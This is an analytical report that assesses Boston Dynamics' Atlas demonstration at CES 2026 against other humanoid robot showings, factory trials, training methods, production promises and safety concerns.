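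Even so, operators caused many of the failures in 2015. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the problem but came away from the contest thinking it was the operators. The engineer at CES therefore deserves some of the credit for the clean run.

Small differences from the practice course also caused trouble. The winning team struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell. CHIMP, a robot on tracks that was supposed to be almost impossible to tip over, toppled at a doorway where the floor sloped by two or three degrees. Three of the teams using Atlas, including IHMC, had software errors they had missed in long testing on replicas of the course. Atkeson and colleagues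 concluded that robots that had looked convincing in their makers' videos mostly did badly when somebody else set the test.

One Atlas got through both days without falling or needing anyone to touch it. *No Falls, No Resets*, a second paper by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, explains how its team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, achieved this. The robot walked at 10 centimetres a second, taking a 40-centimetre step every four seconds. Its software also detected when the robot was about to make itself fall, for instance by pushing too hard against a wall. It calculated where a foot would have to be for the body to come to rest, as in the pendulum model, and shifted that point to allow for outside forces. If the point came too near the edge of the area under the feet, the software froze the arms while the legs kept balancing.

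On the second day, the robot's forearm failed during the cutting task and wedged the drill into the wall, which pushed the robot backwards. The software stopped the movement, and an operator then worked out how to free the robot. The recovery required both the software and the operator, which is why the team scored 14 of 16 points without a fall.

Atlas's rise from the floor at CES looks better when compared with DARPA's 2015 contest, where most humanoids fell and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. The hydraulic Atlas was too top-heavy and its arms were too weak to get up reliably. But DARPA had required the teams that joined late to show that their robots could stand up from lying down, and Sofge noted that none of these robots did it after a real fall in the contest. Standing up on cue, as Atlas did at CES, is much easier than getting up after a real fall.

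### The fall in 2017

Raibert's demonstration two years later was mainly about computer vision. Atlas had to use its own cameras to find a box on the stage and pick it up. At first it missed the box, and Raibert told the audience that things do not always work. Then Atlas found the box, lifted it and put it down.

Next, an assistant steered SpotMini, the forerunner of Spot, to pull the box away whenever Atlas bent down, so Atlas had to find it again. When SpotMini stopped, Atlas picked up the box and carried it towards the back of the stage. Digital Trends reported that Atlas tripped on a stage light there and fell behind a curtain. "I wish I could pretend it was supposed to do that," Raibert said.

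Journalists disagreed about whether Atlas or a person had been in control. Gizmodo's *Watch ATLAS the Robot Autonomously Fall Off a Stage* described a robot walking around by itself. Ackerman and Guizzo (2017) wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Video Friday* column that "the human driving Atlas" had accidentally walked it off the stage. The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics’ robot fell off stage and the internet totally missed it* (2017) gives the likeliest explanation, which is that Atlas handled the box on its own and a person took over for the exit.

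Gizmodo credited The Next Web as its source and left out the change of control, so its article is not independent evidence against this. *Incident 308* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, still wrongly calls the robot autonomous, and an automatic classification lists AI as the main cause. The entry is based on two items, one of which is Gizmodo's article.

If a person was steering, the fall was largely an operator error of a kind common in 2015. The operator probably did not see the light or misjudged the distance to it, and the balance software could not recover from the trip. Gizmodo reported that the same exit had gone well in rehearsal.

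This exit is the closest precedent for the Las Vegas run, because in both cases a person chose the robot's path and software kept it upright. Atlas did better in Las Vegas, where it also had better hardware. But the earlier part of the 2017 demonstration was more demanding than anything Atlas attempted on the CES stage. It had to locate an object and decide how to reach for it while someone deliberately interfered, and it failed once in front of the audience before it succeeded.

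### Tesla's Optimus among the guests

On 10 October 2024, Tesla let its Optimus robots mix with guests on a film studio lot near Los Angeles. The robots danced, poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported that Tesla employees oversaw many of these interactions by remote control, while the robots walked without outside control. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had asked for the robots about three weeks before the event, and there was no time to get the software ready.

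Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and Tesla did not respond to its questions. But some guests said afterwards that the robots had help, and a video appeared to show one robot acknowledging it. Fortune (2025) quotes the robot as saying, "Today, I’m assisted by a human; I’m not yet fully autonomous."

Musk did not mention on the webcast that someone was operating the robots' hands. Understanding AI (2026) quotes him as telling the crowd that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would "walk among you". Both statements were accurate, but they gave listeners little reason to suspect a human operator. Gene Munster, a fund manager who attended, later admitted to having been "fooled".

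Atlas and Optimus both relied on people. The engineer in Las Vegas gave Atlas directions, and Jackowski disclosed this. Tesla's operators supplied Optimus's conversation and hand movements, which were among the abilities Musk was advertising when he told the crowd that the robot could serve drinks or babysit. Failing to disclose the operators' role misled viewers about those abilities.

Tesla's demonstration still showed that Optimus's hands and arms could hold and tilt a bottle, even though a person was controlling the robot remotely as it poured drinks. The Atlas demonstration gave no evidence of this ability because the robot's hands stayed empty. Optimus also stood within arm's reach of guests, where a fall could have hurt someone, while Atlas was mostly alone on stage.

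### The Russian robot that fell while waving

The demonstration most like the one in Las Vegas took place eight weeks earlier and went badly. Aidol, a humanoid from a Russian start-up of the same name, walked onto a stage in Moscow on 11 November 2025 with two people beside it. Meduza's *Russia’s AI robot stumbles and falls on its face in debut appearance* (2025) reported that the robot lost its balance and fell as it tried to wave. The organisers cut the presentation short. According to Euronews' *Russia’s first AI-powered humanoid robot AIDOL collapses during its onstage debut* (2025), staff rushed to hide the robot behind black curtains.

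Aidol was about the size of the Atlas prototype. Storyboard18 (2025) listed it at six feet and 209 pounds (about 1.83 metres and 95 kilograms). The company had advertised that it could operate autonomously for up to six hours, but it is unclear whether a person was steering it when it fell.

Vladimir Vitukhin, the company's chief executive, suggested that poor lighting or a malfunction caused the fall. BGR's *Russia's First AI-Powered Robot Faceplanted During Its Public Reveal* (2025) reported that the team blamed calibration and the effect of the lighting on the robot's camera. Lighting can make a robot fall only if its software uses the camera for walking or balance. The controller that Sleiman and colleagues described for Atlas had no camera input, so if Atlas ran similar software at CES, the stage lights could not have made it fall in this way.

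Several robots have lost their balance while making similar gestures. Running Man fell during its victory routine, and one of the parkour robots stumbled in 2021 as it pumped its arm. Running Man also had a damaged hip, so the gesture was not the only cause of its fall, but the shift in weight from a wave can topple a robot that is already slightly off balance. Atlas waved repeatedly in Las Vegas without a problem, which is a modest achievement.

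A single demonstration, whether it ends in a fall like Aidol's or goes cleanly, doesn't prove how reliable a robot is. BGR reported that Aidol came back for a second demonstration and stayed upright, with a little help. Semafor's *Russian robot’s viral tumble shows messy reality of humanoids* (2025) described the robot as an impressive achievement for a small team that said it had no backing from the state or a large corporation. Boston Dynamics had been developing robots for decades, so Atlas could be expected at least to walk and wave better than a newcomer's robot.

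### Laundry and boxing at CES

Other companies at CES 2026 showed robots attempting household jobs. CLOiD, from the South Korean electronics maker LG, has a head and two arms on a wheeled base. Wheels make balance much easier, because a robot on a wide enough base stays up even if its motors stop.

LG had planned scenes in which CLOiD would take milk from a refrigerator, put a croissant in an oven and fold the laundry. At the company's press conference, it took a towel from an executive and put it in a washing machine. Tom's Guide's *LG CLOiD robot just stole the show at CES 2026* (2026) described the movements as so slow that it was a stretch to say the robot had started the laundry.

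Folding was harder, and visitors to LG's booth saw different results. Asia Business Daily's *AI Home Robot 'LG CLOiD' Demonstrates Housework at Pre-Booth Tour* (2026) described CLOiD folding a towel exactly in half and then twice more, a little less tidily than a person would. Tom's Guide's *I saw the LG CLOiD robot fold laundry at CES 2026* (2026) reported that it left a towel in a crumpled heap. Both accounts could be right, because a towel lands differently every time. If LG had shown the folding only once, the public would have seen only one of these results and drawn the wrong conclusion.

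The Onero H1, a wheeled robot from the home-automation company SwitchBot, made a more revealing mistake while loading a washing machine. TechRadar's journalist watched it pick up a yellow garment from a couch, roll to the machine, open the door and put the garment inside. Part of the garment was still hanging out, so the door would not close. The robot didn't notice or try to fix the problem. A person would push the rest in without thinking, but a robot has to detect that the door is still open, work out why and choose a remedy. Atlas's stage routine never required it to do this.

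EngineAI, a Chinese company, brought small humanoids that danced, tumbled and boxed. The tumbling was impressive, but TechRadar's journalist never saw a robot land a punch. A robot can tumble by following stored movements and correcting its balance, but to hit an opponent, it has to judge where the opponent is and where it will be a moment later. Working with moving objects requires similar judgment, which a walk across an empty stage doesn't test.

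Visitors often had to guess who was controlling these robots. The journalist shook hands with the M1, a shuffling humanoid from Zeroth, and thought it "appeared to be teleoperated". Jackowski's openness about the engineer was unusual for the fair.

### Martial arts and a half-marathon

Two events in Beijing later that winter and spring were physically far harder than the Atlas run.

In February 2026, Unitree's humanoids performed martial arts with human performers at the Spring Festival Gala, China's new year television show. Understanding AI reported that the robots spun, jumped and did backflips closely in sync, without teleoperation. A year earlier, the robots at the gala had only walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. Atlas's stage demonstration was much closer to that earlier act, although reports from Las Vegas describe a more fluid walk.

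Unitree's gala robots must have followed a routine that the choreographers had worked out beforehand to stay in time with people and music, as Atlas did in its 2020 dance video, so the absence of an operator is not evidence that they were making decisions. At CES, a person steered Atlas. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that performances like the gala routine are easier than they look because "the floor doesn’t do anything." A box or a bag of crisps moves or changes shape when a robot touches it, and the robot has to allow for that.

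The half-marathon on 19 April 2026 tested speed and endurance. More than 100 teams entered, and the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) described a 21.1-kilometre course with more than ten types of terrain. The robots ran in a separate lane from the human runners. The winner, built by the smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record, at an average of about 25 kilometres an hour. In the first race, in 2025, only 6 of 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

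Heat is a particular problem over such a distance. Motors warm up as they work, and Understanding AI reported that Unitree's G1 can work for only 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes' rest. PBS (2026) quoted an Honor engineer, Du Xiaodi, who said the runner had a powerful liquid-cooling system and that the technology might later be useful in industry. A few minutes of walking and standing in a ballroom could not show whether Atlas overheats, which is a serious gap in the evidence for a machine that is supposed to work in a factory around the clock.

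The race also had the clearest rules on human control. Teams used either autonomous navigation or remote control, and CGTN (2026) reported that the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. A remotely controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, about 4 per cent faster than the eventual winner, an autonomous robot. The adjustment raised the Honor robot's time to about 57 minutes and 59 seconds, so the autonomous robot won by more than seven minutes. Daily Sabah's *Humanoid robot outpaces humans in half-marathon Beijing race* (2026) reported that about 40 per cent of the robots navigated by themselves.

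Autonomous navigation in a marked lane is a narrow skill, and the runners had no objects to handle. But that skill includes deciding where the robot should go, which the engineer did for Atlas in Las Vegas.

News reports also gave two different robots the same name. CGTN used the name Lightning for the remotely controlled robot that finished first, while Smithsonian Magazine used it for the autonomous winner. The Beijing government called the winner Shandian, Chinese for lightning. As with the two Atlases at CES, a reader could easily have credited one robot with what another had done.

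### Where the Atlas run stood

| Demonstration | Task | Human control | Disclosure of control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Man (Atlas), 2015 | eight disaster-response tasks | operators chose targets and could correct steps | contest allowed it openly | finished on the second day, then fell |
| Hydraulic Atlas, 2017 | find and lift a box, then leave | probably only for the exit | unclear | lifted the box, fell on the way out |
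| Optimus, October 2024 | serve and entertain guests | many of the interactions | Musk did not mention it | served guests |
| Aidol, November 2025 | walk and wave | unclear | unclear | fell |
| **Electric Atlas, January 2026** | stand up, walk, gesture | an engineer steered | Jackowski disclosed it | no fall |
| CLOiD and Onero H1, January 2026 | laundry | unclear | unclear | slow, with mistakes |
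| Unitree, February 2026 | martial arts with backflips | no teleoperation | not applicable | completed the routine |
| Half-marathon winner, April 2026 | run 21.1 km | none for navigation | separate categories | won in 50:26 |

The Atlas run was among the least physically difficult demonstrations on this list. Backflips and a half-marathon at 25 kilometres an hour demand much more of a robot's motors and balance than walking on a level stage, and the 2015 course demanded a wider range of movements. Only Aidol attempted something of similar difficulty. A robot with ordinary joints could not have copied the way Atlas got up or fully turned its torso, but these movements showed the design of its joints more than its strength or endurance. The Chinese events also came one to three months after CES, and humanoids were improving quickly. By August 2026, one had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, when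 the best time at the same games a year earlier had been over 20 seconds.

The run also lacked a useful task. Optimus served drinks with human help, CLOiD and the Onero H1 attempted laundry, and the hydraulic Atlas had carried a box and turned valves. Most of these attempts were slow or flawed, and an audience would have enjoyed them less than the smooth walk in Las Vegas. But they were better tests, because onlookers could check the result of each, such as whether a washing-machine door was closed. The electric Atlas did its comparable work, placing roof mouldings in a rack, at the exhibition booth.

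In the same 2017 column that mentioned the fall, Ackerman and Guizzo quoted Péter Fankhauser of the Swiss company ANYbotics on repeated demonstrations of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at an oil-industry congress in Turkey. It climbed stairs, got past obstacles and inspected equipment autonomously about ten times a day for a week. Fankhauser did not say how many runs failed, but about 70 public runs would have given visitors far more evidence of the robot's reliability than one.

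Disclosure was the Atlas demonstration's strongest point in these comparisons. Boston Dynamics was more open about human control than many exhibitors at CES, and more open than Tesla, whose guests learned about the operators from one another and from the press. The 2015 contest was also open about human control, but Robohub noted that many people who watched the videos of falling robots did not know how much of it was involved. The half-marathon went furthest, because its organisers required every team to declare how it controlled its robot and penalised human help. Boston Dynamics disclosed that an engineer was steering Atlas, but not which movements the engineer chose or what device sent the commands.

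## How close was Atlas to doing factory work?

In October 2025, Boston Dynamics took the Atlas prototype to Hyundai's car factory near Savannah to try a real job, parts sequencing. It invited the CBS programme *60 Minutes* to film the trial, and CBS broadcast the report on 4 January 2026, the evening before the Las Vegas demonstration. The trial is better evidence about factory work than the stage walk, because Atlas handled parts and nobody steered it.

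### The trial in Georgia

Atlas had to sort roof racks for the assembly line. The Robot Report's *Boston Dynamics shows Atlas humanoid working at Georgia Hyundai plant* (2026) described workers watching the robot practise this without human help. Weindl also called the work autonomous in *Atlas sorts car parts*. Jackowski told CBS that Atlas had never before left the laboratory to do real work.

Boston Dynamics says it focused on this one application throughout 2025, partly because sequencing involves varied tasks and surroundings and partly because it could save customers money. The Georgia plant already had more than 1,000 industrial robots alongside nearly 1,500 employees, so most of the jobs that suit a conventional robot arm had already been automated. "The work left to automate is difficult because the tasks vary so much," Playter said at CES, as quoted by Crowe.

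It is less clear whether Atlas did the job or practiced it. Boston Dynamics calls the trial Atlas's "first deployment", but The Robot Report and The American Bazaar, an online newspaper that summarised the broadcast, wrote that the robot "practiced". If Atlas had been supplying the line, a misplaced rack would have delayed a worker or gone on the wrong car. None of these accounts mentions its racks going to the line, so "practice" is the safer word.

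The accounts also contain no figures for speed or errors. Boston Dynamics does not say how many racks Atlas sorted, how long each one took, how many it dropped or how often an engineer stepped in. "Without human help" could therefore mean that Atlas worked alone all day or only for a few minutes of filming. The most useful estimate of its maturity came from Playter, who said in the same broadcast that it could be several years before Atlas became a full-time worker at Hyundai.

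### Ten failures a shift

The missing error rate matters because a factory robot repeats the same action so often. If Atlas picked 1,000 parts in an eight-hour shift, about one every 29 seconds, and 99 per cent of the picks succeeded, it would fail ten times, or once every 48 minutes on average.

In sequencing, a single failure can also make the whole rack wrong, because every part must be in its place. The last column below assumes racks of 20 parts and independent failures.

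| Success rate per pick | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift without a failure | Racks with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | almost 0% | 64% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2% |

If a person needs three minutes to fix each failure, a robot with a 99 per cent success rate takes up half an hour of that person's shift. One employee could then look after at most 16 robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

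How often Atlas would need help depends partly on whether it can detect and correct its own mistakes. At a 99 per cent success rate, it would call for help about once per shift instead of ten times if it corrected nine out of ten failed picks itself. A dropped rack is fairly easy to detect, but a rack in the wrong slot is harder because the robot may record the placement as a success. Nobody would then find the error until a worker reached for the part.

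Boston Dynamics could measure all this quickly. In three shifts, one robot could attempt the 3,000 or so picks needed to demonstrate a success rate of 99.9 per cent. The company and its customers already publish performance figures for its older robots. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reported that two Spots at a Singapore plant of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries had made more than 90,000 inspections since April, with 99 per cent of their missions successful. Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) put Stretch's current pace at about 800,000 boxes a week. That figure measures volume rather than reliability, but warehouses would hardly give a robot so much work if it kept failing. The company's announcements about Atlas include neither kind of figure.

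### From demonstrations to a policy

Boston Dynamics teaches Atlas to handle objects mainly by example. The CBS crew watched Kevin Bergamin, a machine learning scientist at the company, put on a virtual reality headset and guide the robot's arms and hands to teach it to stack cups and tie a knot. The operator repeats a task until the robot succeeds, according to CBS News.

Each repetition produces a recording of the robot's camera images, its joint positions and the operator's commands at every moment. A training program feeds the images and joint positions to a neural network, compares the network's command with the operator's, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After enough examples, the network can replace the operator. It receives the current camera images, issues the next command, and repeats this until the task is finished.

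This method's weakness is that the recordings cover only situations the operator encountered. If the policy closes the hand a centimetre too far to the left, for example, and the part hangs at an angle that appears in no recording, the next command is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors build up. Engineers can counter this by recording the task from many starting positions and by adding corrections, as they did at the CES booth.

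The joint work with the Toyota Research Institute also tested how well Atlas copes with changes. Toyota (2025) described a video in which the robot unpacked parts from a crate and sorted them while people moved the crate, partly closed it and put parts on the floor. Atlas coped with these changes, which is good evidence that the policy was reacting to camera images rather than replaying a fixed routine.

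Recording training data takes longer when the parts and conditions vary. With 20 kinds of part, 10 shelf positions and 5 kinds of lighting, there are 1,000 combinations, and recording each once for two minutes would take more than 33 hours. A good policy doesn't need data on every combination, since it can often apply what it learned from one to another, but how far it can do so is the main uncertainty. Parada said at CES that real-world data is costly to collect, and that DeepMind was therefore looking for ways to train Atlas without showing it every object in advance.

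Whole-body movements are easier to teach because most of the practice can take place in a simulator. After CBS's correspondent, Bill Whitaker, did jumping jacks in a motion-capture suit, more than 4,000 simulated copies of Atlas learned them in six hours. Objects are harder to simulate than a floor, and Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* lists friction, soft materials and odd lighting among the details that can make a task that worked in a simulator fail in reality.

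### Why hands are harder than a flat floor

In March 2026, Quanta Magazine asked several roboticists why humanoids had become so good at moving around but were still so poor at handling objects (*Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?*). Much of their answer concerned force.

A hand that the software controls by position behaves like a spring. If the commanded position is a distance x beyond an object's surface, the hand presses on the object with a force F = kx, where k is the hand's stiffness. With a stiff hand (k = 10,000 newtons per metre), a 5-millimetre error produces 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag, which could crack a plastic clip. A hand 20 times softer would press with only 2.5 newtons, but it would sag 2 centimetres under a 1-kilogram part, and the part would miss its slot.

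The robot therefore has to be soft in some directions and stiff in others, depending on the task. Scott Kuindersma, who had led robotics research at Boston Dynamics, gave the example of writing on a whiteboard, where the arm should be soft towards the board and stiff along it. Engineers have been able to program this for more than 40 years, provided they know the robot, the task and the surroundings in detail. Nobody has yet found a general way for a robot to work out how soft or stiff to be in each direction when it handles an unfamiliar object.

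Moving slowly partly avoids the problem. When a hand with effective mass m and stiffness k meets a rigid object at speed v, the peak force is roughly v√(mk). For a 4-kilogram arm and the stiff hand above, that is 100 newtons at half a metre per second but only 10 newtons at a tenth of that speed. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Quanta Magazine that many impressive systems rely on moving slowly. The magazine said this partly explains why Atlas "moves like molasses" when it grasps car parts but is so graceful when it touches only the floor. Atlas's fluid walk in Las Vegas was therefore a poor guide to how fast it could do its intended job.

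Demonstrations do not solve this because, according to Kuindersma, many of the signals needed for force control are missing from videos and human demonstrations. Parada acknowledged that DeepMind's models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, basically learn to go from one pose to the next, and said the team had been surprised how far this could take them. Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers, but Kuindersma had told CBS that the operators still found it hard to control the grippers' force precisely. A policy that copies the operators has the same limitations.

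Kuindersma also said it was an overstatement that every useful task needs force control. For sequencing, Hyundai's target for 2028, Atlas can probably put a roof moulding in a slot by moving slowly to the right position. Assembly, the target for 2030, includes jobs such as pushing a connector in until it clicks, where the part's resistance is often the best sign that the job has gone right. The 2030 target is therefore much harder to meet, even if Atlas succeeds at sequencing.

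The roboticists disagreed about the solution. Russ Tedrake of MIT, who works on the same type of model that Atlas uses, thinks the hardware is already "incredibly capable" when a person controls it remotely, and wants far more training data. Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, thinks current AI models have the wrong design altogether. Hyundai's plan to collect data from its factories should succeed if Tedrake is right, but more data of the same kind will help much less if Park is.

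### Stairs and doors

Quanta Magazine also asked whether Atlas and Agility Robotics' Digit could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility. Kuindersma said, "I don't think it's totally solved." He had recently left Boston Dynamics after many years, so he knew the robot well and no longer had to promote it.

The important word in the question was "any", because both robots can probably manage a particular staircase that their engineers have prepared for. An unfamiliar door is difficult for the same reason as an unfamiliar car part. The robot has to push on the door to find out how heavy it is and which way it swings.

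This hardly matters for Hyundai's first application, because a parts store has a level floor and the company can remove any doors from the robot's route. It matters more for the claim that Atlas is a general-purpose machine that customers can move from one job to another. Understanding AI also pointed out that robots struggle with long tasks made up of many different parts, such as putting a bed together. Sequencing avoids this problem too, because the robot repeats the same short task throughout a shift.

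Atlas made visible progress with heavy objects. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Manipulation Is the New Frontier* describes a May 2026 video in which Atlas wrapped both arms around a 23-kilogram refrigerator, carried it to a table and turned its torso 180 degrees to put it down. The turn, which had looked like a stunt on stage, saved the robot several steps while it carried the refrigerator.

### The promises after eleven months

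| Announced in January 2026 | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Production of the product Atlas starts at once | in production, with about four robots a month reported in May |
| Robots go to the training centre and to Google DeepMind in 2026 | robots at work in the centre, no published total, delivery to DeepMind unconfirmed |
| The training centre opens in 2026 | pilot from June, full operation from 22 September |
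| Other customers follow in early 2027 | tests at GlobalFoundries due to start in early 2027 |
| A plant for 30,000 robots a year by 2028 | still planned |
| Parts sequencing from 2028, assembly by 2030 | both dates unchanged |

The training centre is the promise Hyundai has most clearly kept. Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* that Atlas was training there to sequence parts and prepare materials for transport within the plant. Hyundai intends to move the centre in 2027 to a building about ten times as large.

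The robots in the centre are still being trained. 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026) reports Boston Dynamics' statement that trainers there control Atlas by teleoperation. According to The Korea Daily, a documentary that the two companies made with Bloomberg Media Studio shows Atlas lifting a wheel with its tyre and working near a second Atlas, while researchers beside it watch their monitors. The newspaper did not report whether a policy or a trainer was controlling the robot in those scenes.

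Production has much further to go. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Semafor report from May that Boston Dynamics was making only four Atlas robots a month. At that pace it would build 48 a year, while Hyundai's planned plant is supposed to build 30,000. The monthly figure is seven months old, and production may well have sped up since. In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million centre for manufacturing and AI research in Waltham, Massachusetts, but it expects to take until 2033 to fill the 1,250 new jobs there.

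The large plant does not seem to exist yet. The Korea Daily wrote on 1 October that Hyundai "has built" it, but nine days earlier a Hyundai official told Lee that the group was still planning it. The Chinese report of 4 October also described it as a future project. The Korea Daily's article is a translation from Korean, so a mistranslated tense is the most likely explanation.

Hyundai plans to put about 25,000 Atlas robots into Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years. Pearl cites outside experts who estimate that each Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build, and that this could fall to $30,000 after 50,000 robots. If today's cost applies to roughly the fiftieth robot, reaching $30,000 would require the cost to fall by about 14 per cent each time total output doubled. Boston Dynamics says it cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80 per cent between the prototype and the product,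 which is encouraging, though the first savings are usually the easiest.

The most concrete technical advance since CES is a new hand. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) reported in October that it has four fingers and 13 degrees of freedom, up from seven in the previous hand. Boston Dynamics built the old hand to grasp objects and the new one to manipulate them, for instance by turning a part between the fingers or holding a drill and pulling its trigger. The hand has pressure sensors across its fingertips and palm, and the company designed it so that it can be simulated accurately. That could help with the shortage of force data, because a policy training in simulation receives data on simulated resistance, whereas a person with a headset does not feel any resistance.

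Jackowski said the company left out the little finger because it would add cost, bulk and possible breakdowns without much benefit. Alberto Rodriguez, the company's director of robot behaviour, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by the journalist Dave Lee (2026) in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. He complained that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. The published evidence for the new hand is again a video from its maker, but a factory would need to know how many thousand picks the hand survives.

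Several of the people who built Atlas and made the promises have since left. Saunders, the former chief technology officer, had gone to Google DeepMind before CES, Kuindersma had left by March, and Playter resigned as chief executive early in the year. Rohit Prasad took over as chief executive on 7 October. He had been head scientist for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant and has worked mainly on AI, not robotics, which fits the view that Atlas's software now limits it more than its body does. Jackowski stayed and became chief product and technology officer.

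GlobalFoundries, the first customer from outside the car industry, also wants to start with tests. According to a November article in The Korea Daily, the tests will begin early in 2027 and are meant to find out which jobs Atlas can do at a semiconductor factory, although the headline described the robot as "deployed" there. Interest from an unrelated company that has used Spot for more than four years is better evidence of demand than Hyundai's order, but it doesn't show that Atlas can do the work.

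Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) described a gradual deployment that begins at the Savannah plant, so a handful of robots could be enough for Hyundai to meet its 2028 date for sequencing. Hyundai may also have to negotiate with Kia's union, which has demanded a special body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Boston Dynamics, however, says most customers should recover their costs within two years, according to The Decoder. Hyundai can meet its 2028 date even if Brooks is right, because it owns Boston Dynamics and can run the robots at a loss for as long as it thinks the data are worth it. A second order from an unrelated customer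 that had used the first batch would be better evidence that Atlas pays for itself.

### A heavy robot that can fall

Brooks also advised people "to not come closer than 3 meters to a full size walking robot", because it might fall. That distance is reasonable for a machine of Atlas's size. The product version weighs 90 kilograms and can reach 2.3 metres high, so if it toppled with its arms raised, it could hit someone 2.3 metres from its feet, or further away if it stumbled forward first. The top of a rigid pole of Atlas's height, 1.9 metres, would hit the ground at about 27 kilometres an hour, though this is only a rough guide because a robot would bend as it fell.

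Falls are also why the emergency stop, the usual safety measure for factory robots, works badly for a two-legged robot. It cuts the robot's power, which makes an arm bolted to the floor harmless, or nearly so, but makes a two-legged robot collapse.

Atlas's main safeguard is to pause when someone comes close, and the product version has cameras with a 360-degree view (Boston Dynamics, 2026). The pause should prevent the robot from walking into people or hitting them with a part. It protects them less if Atlas falls, because the robot must keep balancing while paused, and a broken motor can make it fall.

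A larger safety radius would protect people better but leave the robot less time to work. If 20 people an hour walk past and each makes the robot wait 15 seconds, it loses five minutes an hour, or about 8 per cent of its output. Boston Dynamics' press release gives neither the radius nor the time Atlas needs to stop.

Atlas still falls. During the *60 Minutes* visit it went down while attempting a duck walk, and Kuindersma said the team loved it when such things happened, because they often learned something about the robot. In a factory, even rare falls would add up. Boston Dynamics has not published how often Atlas falls, but if each of 25,000 robots worked 16 hours a day and fell once in 1,000 hours, there would be 400 falls a day across Hyundai's plants. Playter cited the lack of safety standards as one reason to keep humanoids out of homes for now. Factories are easier, because the owner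 can train everyone who works there and mark out where the robots walk. But in the documentary from the training centre, the researchers stand right next to Atlas, well inside Brooks's 3 metres.

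## How did commentators read the demonstration?

Most published verdicts came from journalists, investors and Hyundai's workers, within about three weeks of the event. No roboticist from outside the company seems to have assessed the stage run in print, so the verdicts are better evidence of how the run looked than of how the robot worked. The experts whom Ars Technica and Quanta Magazine interviewed later in 2026 discussed humanoids in general.

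### A landmark for humanoids

Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, the journalist who had watched robots struggle at a DARPA contest more than ten years earlier, was the most enthusiastic. He called Atlas a "stunning achievement" and "probably the truest representation of the current state of humanoid robots". That week he had played noughts and crosses against a robot that could not put its foam pieces in the right places, and he had seen far more dancing humanoids than he liked. Having just watched dozens of robots, he could rank Atlas better than a viewer who had seen only one, and he also knew about Atlas's factory work at the booth.

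His more specific claims are harder to support. He wrote that none of Atlas's skills seemed "built just specifically for the day". That is fair for the rise from the floor and the turning torso, which were already in the April 2024 video, but the policy that handled roof mouldings at the booth had needed new data and several days of training. He also thought Atlas had a better sense of its surroundings than most robots at the fair. The walk doesn't support this, because an engineer chose the robot's path. The parts sequencing is some evidence for it, but only for finding mouldings and slots.

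One Atlas drove a vehicle, opened a door and finished all eight tasks in the DARPA contest in 2015, though a Boston Dynamics executive told Ulanoff that the Atlas of that contest "couldn't do anything". The electric Atlas moves far more smoothly but attempted much less on stage in Las Vegas.

Ulanoff also predicted that Atlas would not "overpromise and underdeliver", and bet that it would be the first home humanoid that didn't disappoint. It is too early to judge either prediction. In October, Pearl still described Boston Dynamics' shift from making viral videos to large-scale manufacturing as something the company expected.

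Gizmodo (2026), another technology site, answered "Not really" to the question of whether CES 2026 had a breakout product that everyone talked about. This is only weak evidence against Ulanoff's view, because Gizmodo was judging the whole fair, including phones, laptops and smart glasses.

### The "Best Robot" award

Atlas also won the "Best Robot" prize from CNET Group, which publishes CNET, Mashable, PCMag, ZDNET and Lifehacker. More than 40 of the group's journalists chose the finalists, according to *Best of CES 2026 awards announced* (Yeo and Bell, 2026). A product had to come from an official exhibitor and do at least one of three things: introduce a meaningful new idea, solve a real consumer problem, or set a higher standard for performance, design or quality. The criteria did not require testing, so a robot could win on its design alone.

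Hyundai Motor Group's *Boston Dynamics Atlas Named 'Best Robot' in Best of CES™ 2026 Awards* (2026) quotes CNET Group's two main reasons for the award. The prototype had impressed the panel with its "naturalistic walking gait", and the product version was sleek and ready to go into Hyundai's factories "from this year". The panel made clear that the prototype was the robot that walked, and its praise of the gait agrees with other reports from the room. Hyundai's announcement of the prize puts the start of factory work in 2028, so the panel's date was wrong. The first robots were going to a training centre and to Google DeepMind, and the panel may have mistaken those deliveries for the start of factory work.

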